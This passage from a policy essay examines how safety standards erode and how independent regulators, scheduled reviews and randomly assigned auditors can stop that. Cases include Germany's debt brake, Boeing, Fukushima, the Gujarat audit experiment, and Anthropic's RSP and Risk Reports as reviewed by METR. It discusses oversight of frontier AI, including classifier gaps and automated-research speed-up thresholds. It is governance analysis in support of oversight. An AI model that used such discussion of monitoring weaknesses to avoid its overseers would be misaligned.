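The exception for new information explicitly excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods. A factory can't get a looser limit just because the government has become more lenient or a new test gives a lower reading. It needs a new fact that would have led the regulator to set a looser limit originally. The test for telling correction from erosion also refers back to the original decision.

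The exception for factories that tried and failed would be a dangerous model for AI. Under an equivalent clause, a developer that had properly installed its defences but still could not keep out state-backed thieves would have its security standard lowered to whatever it had achieved. A somewhat dirtier river may be tolerable because a later permit can require cleaner discharges, but nobody can recover stolen model weights.

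### Germany's debt brake

Congress can repeal either law the same way it passed it. Other countries have given a rule more protection by putting it in the constitution, where only a supermajority can change it.

Germany made its limit on government borrowing hard to loosen when it adopted the debt brake in 2009. The federal government may run a deficit of no more than 0.35 per cent of GDP a year, after adjustment for the economic cycle, and the sixteen states originally could not run one at all. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency if they adopt a repayment plan. Changing the rule takes two thirds of the Bundestag's members and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

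The Bundestag suspended the debt brake's borrowing limit during the pandemic. The government later moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority into a climate fund. Opposition members of parliament sued, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court voided the transfer. A year later the governing coalition collapsed, largely over whether to suspend the brake again. The rule had real force because ministers who wanted to borrow could not find a legal way to do it.

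The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks they agreed with the Social Democrats and the Greens to loosen it. The three parties held 413 seats in the incoming Bundestag, seven short of the two-thirds majority they needed, so they recalled the outgoing one, where they still had enough votes. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later.

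Defence and related security spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, and this exemption has no ceiling. The amendment also allowed the government to borrow €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate projects, and gave the states some room to borrow. Under the old limit, the federal government could have borrowed about €15 billion a year at 2024 output.

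Part of this relaxation looks like a correction, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection had changed what Germany needed to spend on defence. But its worn-out bridges and railways were an old problem, and the distribution of seats in the new parliament explains the hurry better than any new evidence does. The supermajority requirement did force the sponsors to win over the Greens, who obtained a wider definition of security spending and €100 billion of the new fund for climate measures, but these concessions did not make the relaxation smaller.

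Germany's two-thirds requirement applies to tightening as well as loosening, so it is not strictly a one-way rule. The new exemptions are now as hard to remove as the old limit was to loosen. Under a true one-way rule, a simple majority could tighten the brake again.

A waiting period might have made more difference than a larger majority. In Sweden, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Under such a rule, the German amendment would also have needed two thirds of the new Bundestag, which would have required at least seven votes from outside the three parties.

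### One-way rules inside AI companies

A company can build the same asymmetry into its own procedures. It might let safety staff tighten a safeguard on their own authority but require the board or outside trustees to approve any loosening. Anthropic has adopted parts of this arrangement.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP commits the company to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Competitors' practices can therefore give Anthropic a reason to strengthen these protections, but not to weaken them. Williams and Freund rightly call the unconditional commitments "relatively modest", since Anthropic had already met the ASL-3 standard.

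Anthropic also decides what ASL-3 means. In May 2025, eight days before first applying the ASL-3 security standard, it changed a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the standard. If the promise to maintain ASL-3 had existed then, Anthropic could have made the same change without breaking that promise. The Department of Energy tried something similar when it defined when its own restraint began, but ten states could sue the department.

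Outsiders have much less power over Anthropic. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework. But Anthropic's separate compliance document covers those duties, so breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP might not break the law.

Anthropic has a more unusual rule, which applies whenever the company uses a particular argument. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies partly on marginal risk, an argument that could excuse almost any relaxation.

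The second approval adds less protection if both bodies depend on the same information. Suppose each body wrongly approves a bad case 30 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, both approve it only 9 per cent of the time. If they read the same report and miss the same omission, the figure stays close to 30 per cent. Anthropic's staff write the reports, much as Marshall's staff prepared the single chart that left out temperature. Anthropic reduced this weakness in April 2026 by guaranteeing the Trust regular briefings, in addition to the Trust's new power to request outside reviews.

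None of these powers lets the Trust veto changes to the policy. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. A board with that authority can also repeal any requirement that the Trust approve changes. The Trust has some influence over the board because it elects some directors. But when Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Stockholders lose money when the company holds back a model.

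OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the board can overrule the leaders. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They had accused him of a lack of candour and had not cited a breach of a safety standard, but employees and investors had in practice overruled a board with full legal authority to act.

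A simpler safeguard would be a waiting period, which would stop a company from loosening a rule just when a product would violate it. If Anthropic's policy had delayed every relaxation by 90 days, the footnote of May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. The company would have had to meet the broader security standard or delay its new model. SB 53 doesn't require advance notice, and gives a developer 30 days after a significant change to publish its new framework and the reasons. A waiting period must also apply to its own repeal, or the board could abolish it and relax the standard immediately.

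### The objection from lock-in

The main argument against one-way rules is that people will be reluctant to set a high standard if they can never lower it, and that their mistakes will last. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, made the second point about air conditioners in its *Amicus Brief in NRDC vs Spencer Abraham*. The brief called the rating of 13 the product of a "hurried and haphazard effort" by an outgoing administration and argued that blocking reconsideration would hurt consumers. The department had proposed only 12 for ordinary air conditioners in October 2000, less than four months before it published the 13. The trade magazine Supply House Times reported manufacturers' warnings that in too many states the energy savings would not cover the higher price. The manufacturers expected some people to keep old, inefficient units and some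 poor or elderly people to go without cooling.

The Second Circuit pointed out that anyone who thought the standard too strict could challenge it in court. A court challenge helps if the standard was unlawful when the department wrote it, but not if later evidence undermines it. In 2016, the department estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years, but in 2021 it cut the estimate to 0.25. A revision of that size could overturn the economic case for a standard, and the department would still have no power to lower it.

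The worry about low starting points also makes sense in theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs 5 a year and prevents harm worth 8 a year if a danger is real. The chance that it is real is 70 per cent, and the answer will be known after one year. In the first year, the safeguard is worth 0.6 on average (70 per cent of 8, minus 5). Over ten years:

| Choice | Expected value |
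|---|---|
| Adopt now and never remove | 6.0 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if the danger is real | 18.9 |
| Adopt now and remove if the danger proves unreal | 19.5 |

Under a strict one-way rule, a sensible company would wait to adopt a safeguard, leaving people unprotected for the first year. If the rule made an exception for new evidence, the company would do better to adopt the safeguard at once.

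The history of the appliance law gives the objection only limited support. The minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners rose from 10 to 13 in 2006, and to 14 or 15, depending on the region, in 2023. Officials kept tightening the standard even though they could not loosen it later, but the law also required them to review it and to seek the greatest improvement that was feasible and economically justified. They often acted late, and by 2021 the department had missed legal deadlines for 33 rulemakings, covering roughly half of its standards. Fear of lock-in may have contributed to the delays, but the large number of reviews is a simpler explanation.

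Anthropic's behaviour fits the objection better. When it separated the promises it would keep regardless of competitors from those that depended on what competitors did, it unconditionally promised only a level of safeguards it had already reached. It gave competition as its reason, but a company that expects to be held to its promises also has an incentive to promise little.

The Clean Water Act's exception for new information is the most convincing reply, because it lets regulators correct a mistake without reopening every limit that has become inconvenient. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could have cited its weak biology tests as a reason to redraw a threshold, but not its competitors' refusal to pause.

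The value of such an exception depends on who applies it. In the example above, a company that could claim new evidence whenever it liked would drop the safeguard after the first year even if the danger were real. The expected value would fall to 0.6, compared with 6.0 under a rule with no exceptions. New evidence is also easy to find in AI, because every model brings new test results and some of them will be reassuring. A developer decides for itself whether that evidence justifies relaxing its own framework, while a factory that wants a looser permit has to convince a regulator.

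## Regulators independent of industry and government

Requiring companies to convince a regulator before a standard is loosened protects the standard only if the regulator can refuse without being punished for it. The companies it oversees usually want a looser standard. The government may want one too, for the sake of jobs, exports or an election that will take place before any harm occurs.

A regulator free of both pressures can also solve the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. In the earlier example, a product team had no reason to build safeguards early because it expected the company to go ahead without them. A regulator that counts the harm but not the lost business would make the company wait, and a team that knows this would build the safeguards early.

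### The parts of independence

A regulator can be independent in some ways and not in others.

Staggered terms prevent one government from choosing all of a regulator's officials at once, and allowing dismissal only for misconduct prevents it from firing them for unwelcome decisions. Independence also depends on where officials work next, because those who hope to join the industry have a reason to please it.

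A secure budget protects a regulator from politicians who want to weaken a standard without openly repealing it, which they can do by underfunding enforcement. Fees from industry avoid this problem but can make the regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from another regulator. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

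Access to information means a right to demand documents, inspect premises and run tests. Without it, a regulator sees only what the company chooses to show, as NASA's senior officials saw only what Marshall passed up to them. Technical staff let the regulator interpret the data itself instead of relying on the company to explain it. Such staff are hard to keep when the industry pays several times as much.

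A regulator that cannot stop an activity can only give advice. Requiring approval before sale matters a great deal because a product then stays off the market if the regulator does nothing, whereas a product that can be sold until the regulator objects stays on the market.

### The evidence from central banks

Economists have studied independence most closely in central banks. Governments are tempted to cut interest rates before an election because the extra jobs tend to come sooner than the inflation, so many countries have given the decision to a bank that ministers can't instruct. Kenneth Rogoff (1985) concluded that a government should choose a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does but still cares about other things, because otherwise the bank will do too little when a shock hits the economy. A safety regulator who counted only harm would have a similar fault. If nobody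 could build the safeguards in the earlier example, that regulator would make the company lose 10 in business to avoid an expected harm of 6.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and averaged about 3 per cent inflation. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6 per cent, while Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5. Independence had no clear link with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

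One objection is that countries averse to inflation choose independent central banks. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have kept prices steady under any arrangement. Adam Posen (1993) argued that financial firms, which tend to lose from inflation, lobby for low inflation and for an independent bank to deliver it. On this view, a country that copied Germany's central bank law would gain little unless it also had a strong lobby for low inflation.

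Independence probably does have an effect of its own, though a smaller one than the comparison between countries implies. In May 1997 a new British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates, and yields on long-term government bonds fell sharply that day. This suggests that investors now expected less inflation, even though British attitudes to inflation had not changed overnight.

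Legal independence can also be a poor guide to independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that central banks' legal independence had little connection with inflation in developing countries, where how often governments replaced the governor mattered more. Turkey's President Erdoğan removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the third two days after the bank raised interest rates. The bank later cut rates while inflation was climbing, and by October 2022 annual inflation had passed 85 per cent.

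A safety regulator can be lax for decades before an accident reveals it. The public learns sooner if a central bank has become lax, because statisticians publish inflation figures every month.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case, a flight-control program called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US House transportation committee investigated the crashes. In a September 2020 report, the committee's Democratic majority put much of the blame on Boeing, but also blamed the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft.

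The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA used to appoint these representatives, who reported directly to it, but from 2009 Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

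In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful without important FAA officials knowing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

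The FAA's managers sometimes overruled its specialists, so better information alone would not have been enough. Its engineers worried that debris from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, but managers sided with Boeing. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

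Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who represents the agency and outlawing pressure on those people, but it kept the practice of delegation. Similarly, an AI regulator may be able to use a developer's staff for routine checks, but those staff need to answer to the regulator, and the regulator needs enough expertise to know what to ask them.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

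On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in 2012 that the accident was "a profoundly manmade disaster".

Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials rotated between the two. According to the parliamentary commission that investigated the disaster, the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator did not make TEPCO act. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it asked for more study before building anything, and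 gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster.

The commission also found that Japan's regulators had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power because it was unlikely. The regulators then asked the operators to write the justification for this. TEPCO and the other companies knew more than the people overseeing them and used that advantage to delay or soften new rules.

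Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency in September 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the trade ministry. Parliament must approve the authority's five commissioners, and its staff are not supposed to return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules.

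Even so, the authority has lost some control over how long reactors may run. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on a reactor's operating life, normally 40 years, from the nuclear safety law to one that the trade ministry administers. It also let operators exclude certain shutdown periods when counting those years. The authority's commissioners approved its accompanying plan by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, objecting that no new scientific or technical finding had prompted the plan.

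### How the United States weakened its own regulators

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from safety regulation much earlier. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

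On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which did not amend that law but gave the commission new instructions. The NRC must decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, reconsider the theory behind its radiation limits, and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order also set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said he was given no cause.

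Some of these changes could correct rules that were too strict. According to the order, only two of the reactors that the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. A country that builds no reactors may burn more coal, and scientists disagree about how much harm very low doses of radiation do. But the order combined these questions with a target for nuclear capacity, and wanting more reactors is not evidence that a given dose is safer than previously thought. Commissioners who have just seen a colleague lose his job will find it harder to judge radiation risk separately from that target.

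Such officials have since lost most of their legal protection. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Lower courts sided with her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal at will.

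In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the protection violated the separation of powers and overruled whatever remained of the precedent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, enforcing them and suing companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The NRC appears to be one of them, since it writes and enforces binding safety rules.

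On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service. That ruling was also narrow. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

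Roberts's majority made a serious argument that if an unelected official can ignore the president, voters don't know whom to blame, and the official may come to depend on Congress instead. Japan's old regulator shows the limits of this argument, because it answered to an elected government but voters knew little about what it was allowing.

Congress can still slow a president down by requiring a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority vote that needs at least one member from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. An agency that can't act can't weaken a safety standard, but it also can't block a dangerous product unless the product already needed its approval.

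### AI oversight in late 2026

Three public bodies do most of the official testing or supervision of frontier AI in Europe, Britain and the United States, but none is fully independent.

| Part | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Officials of the European Commission | Officials under a minister | Officials under the commerce secretary |
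| Budget | Within the Commission's | Set by the government | Within a standards agency's |
| Access to models | Legal right | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Technical staff | Own staff, with 60 outside experts | Own testing teams | Own testing teams |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | No |

The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from makers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission does not need the votes of national ministers, who blocked its action against France and Germany in 2003. But developers don't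 need its approval to release a model, so it has to act to stop one.

The office first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since.

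Asking questions is the office's mildest power. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The FAA's oversight of Boeing had a similar weakness. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers now support the office.

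The AI Office also works on AI innovation, and it is part of a Commission that is trying to spread AI through European industry. Japan's old regulator had a similar conflict of interest, but the AI Office's is weaker because the most closely watched developers are American. Pressure on the office may come more from the US government, since enforcement against American companies could worsen already tense relations.

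### Britain's institute and its borrowed access

The UK AI Security Institute has money and expertise, but its testing has no statutory basis. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in a speech and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the department's press release on the changes, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The narrower focus may have been sensible, but a minister could impose it without a vote in parliament, and the department that runs the institute was also courting a company whose models the institute tests.

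Developers let the institute test models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it lost some of that access. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute's director acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided its Mythos 5.1 model, though the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before release. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that testing of the latest models was under way. He conceded that a country dependent on foreign technology can't assume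 such access will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A British law requiring access would not completely solve this, because a developer could decline to sell a model in Britain or obey the US government instead. But it would give the developer a reason to resist a request to withhold a model. Later in October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports, but did not promise to require access. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

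### Federal oversight in the United States

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It tests models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An executive order of June 2026 called for a further voluntary scheme, which would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing.

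In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. Its members include the chairman of the FTC, whom the president can now dismiss at will. The force has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September as voluntary.

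The government can evidently stop a release even without a regulator. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But the same officials can change their minds, as they did over Britain within weeks, without having to show that a model has become any safer.

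The AI Kill Switch Act, one of several bills that would create firmer powers, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to other people. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

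According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three broader proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. That would supply the missing legal power. But the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably could not protect the regulator's head from dismissal, even by putting the office elsewhere. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, so a president who wanted to let a model through would need an official to sign the approval. If the regulator had only a power to block, the official could let the model through by doing nothing.

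## Scheduled reviews and outside auditors

Scheduled reviews make it harder for a standard to weaken through inaction. If the law sets a date for a review, somebody has to examine the standard, or the plant or product it covers, even when nothing has gone wrong. This helps because, as Rasmussen found, a lapsed safeguard can go unnoticed until there is an accident.

A review schedule can still fail if nobody keeps to it, or if the reviewer has a reason not to find problems. The United States has missed deadlines under its air pollution rules for decades, and an experiment in India measured the second problem.

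### Five years for clean air

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common air pollutants, including lead, ozone and fine particles. In 1977 Congress ordered it to complete a thorough review of the limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. A committee of independent scientists advises on each review, and citizens can sue the agency if it misses a deadline.

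The EPA has often missed its five-year deadline for reviewing air quality standards. In 1978 it limited lead to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Its staff reviewed newer research in the 1980s and in 1990 suggested considering lower levels, but the agency did not change the limit. In 2004 an environmental group sued in Missouri, which had a large lead smelter, and a federal court set a deadline for the review. The EPA should have completed six reviews by October 2008, when it cut the limit to 0.15 micrograms, a tenth of the old figure.

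The review timetable for ozone limits became an excuse for delay. The EPA set a limit of 75 parts per billion in 2008, although its scientific advisers had recommended between 60 and 70. It later began to reconsider that limit, but President Obama told it to stop in September 2011, partly because the next scheduled review was due in 2013. The agency missed that date. Campaigners sued, a court gave it until 1 October 2015, and on that day it set a limit of 70.

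The EPA loses little by deciding late, because the old limit stays in force until a new one replaces it. An administration worried about the expense of cleaner air also has a reason to delay, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits. In a lawsuit over a missed deadline, a judge can order the agency to decide by a certain day but can't dictate the decision.

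An agency can also keep closer to its timetable by doing a less thorough review. In 2018, while the EPA was trying to speed up its reviews, it dismissed a panel of experts on particle pollution. In December 2020 it left the limits for fine particles and ozone unchanged. A new administration reopened the decision on particles, and in 2024 the agency lowered the main annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9.

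### Ten years for reactors

Nuclear plants in the European Union are reviewed less often but more effectively. A 2014 directive requires operators to reassess each plant's safety at least every ten years. French operating licences have no fixed end date, so the ten-year review is the main occasion for deciding whether a reactor may keep running and on what terms. The operator checks the reactor against its original requirements and looks for ways to bring it closer to newer designs.

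In 2011, after the third such review of the oldest reactor at Fessenheim, the French regulator allowed the reactor to keep running only if its owner, EDF, thickened the concrete slab beneath it by mid-2013. EDF did the work. In 2021 the regulator set conditions for running 32 of the country's oldest reactors beyond forty years, using the safety goals of the latest French design as a reference.

The EPA reviews its own rule and can expect a lawsuit whatever it decides, whereas EDF has to satisfy an outside regulator and loses money if a reactor stands idle. An AI developer's review would resemble EDF's if the developer had to pass it to keep selling a model.

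The operator still does most of the review work and knows the plant best. Japanese operators also carried out reviews every ten years, but Fukushima's did not lead to a higher sea wall. A schedule guarantees that a review takes place, but the result depends on who conducts it and what they stand to lose.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

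Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this type of audit. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
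- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than the work should have cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures came closer to the engineers' figures earned more.

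To check how honestly auditors reported under the ordinary system, the researchers had the same engineers repeat readings at factories outside the scheme. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Some auditors probably never took the measurements and just wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

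Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from choosing better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the scheme polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. Giving less weight to a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance.

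Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Owners just over the line had little to fear from an honest audit. Better auditing strengthened enforcement of the standard the regulator applied in practice, which was looser than the written one.

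The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

### Why it matters who chooses and pays

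Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient auditor can expect to keep a client for ten years at a profit of 20 a year, and that an honest bad report would lose the client. A false report is then worth 200 to the auditor. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed 4,000 to outweigh that gain. Repeating a fifth of the readings raises the chance to 20 per cent and lowers the required penalty to 1,000. If the client can neither choose nor dismiss the auditor, the auditor has no business to protect, and a small penalty is enough unless the client offers a bribe.

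For the same reason, higher fees alone would probably have changed little. An auditor could take the extra money and still write the reports that clients wanted.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI developers, because few organisations can do the work and each has to learn how a company's systems operate. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. They also expect a market with a few well-known auditors to produce better audits than Gujarat's did, because those auditors have a reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator.

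### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP committed the company to assessing its own risks in a Risk Report every three to six months. The first appeared in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, close to the six-month limit. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the second report, a 186-page document in which the company raised two of its four risk ratings, neither above "low". One increase followed the discovery of a gap that Anthropic had failed to notice for eleven months in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests. That increase was retroactive, so the company must have rated the risk too low before.

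Anthropic chooses the evidence and writes the conclusions. Its policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

METR reviewed parts of both reports anyway. METR (2026) concluded that the first report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The review is good evidence that an outside reviewer can publish an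 unwelcome verdict even when the company controls the reviewer's access.

However, the reviews arrive late. METR's *Updates* dates its two reviews of the August report to 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after Anthropic published it. By then the company had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake at that stage can improve the next report but can't affect the decisions the company based on this one.

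METR also read a private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

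The difference matters because a factor of two is close to Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. A published figure just under a threshold resembles the readings from Gujarat. Anthropic may have been just under its threshold, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close it was.

### METR inside Anthropic

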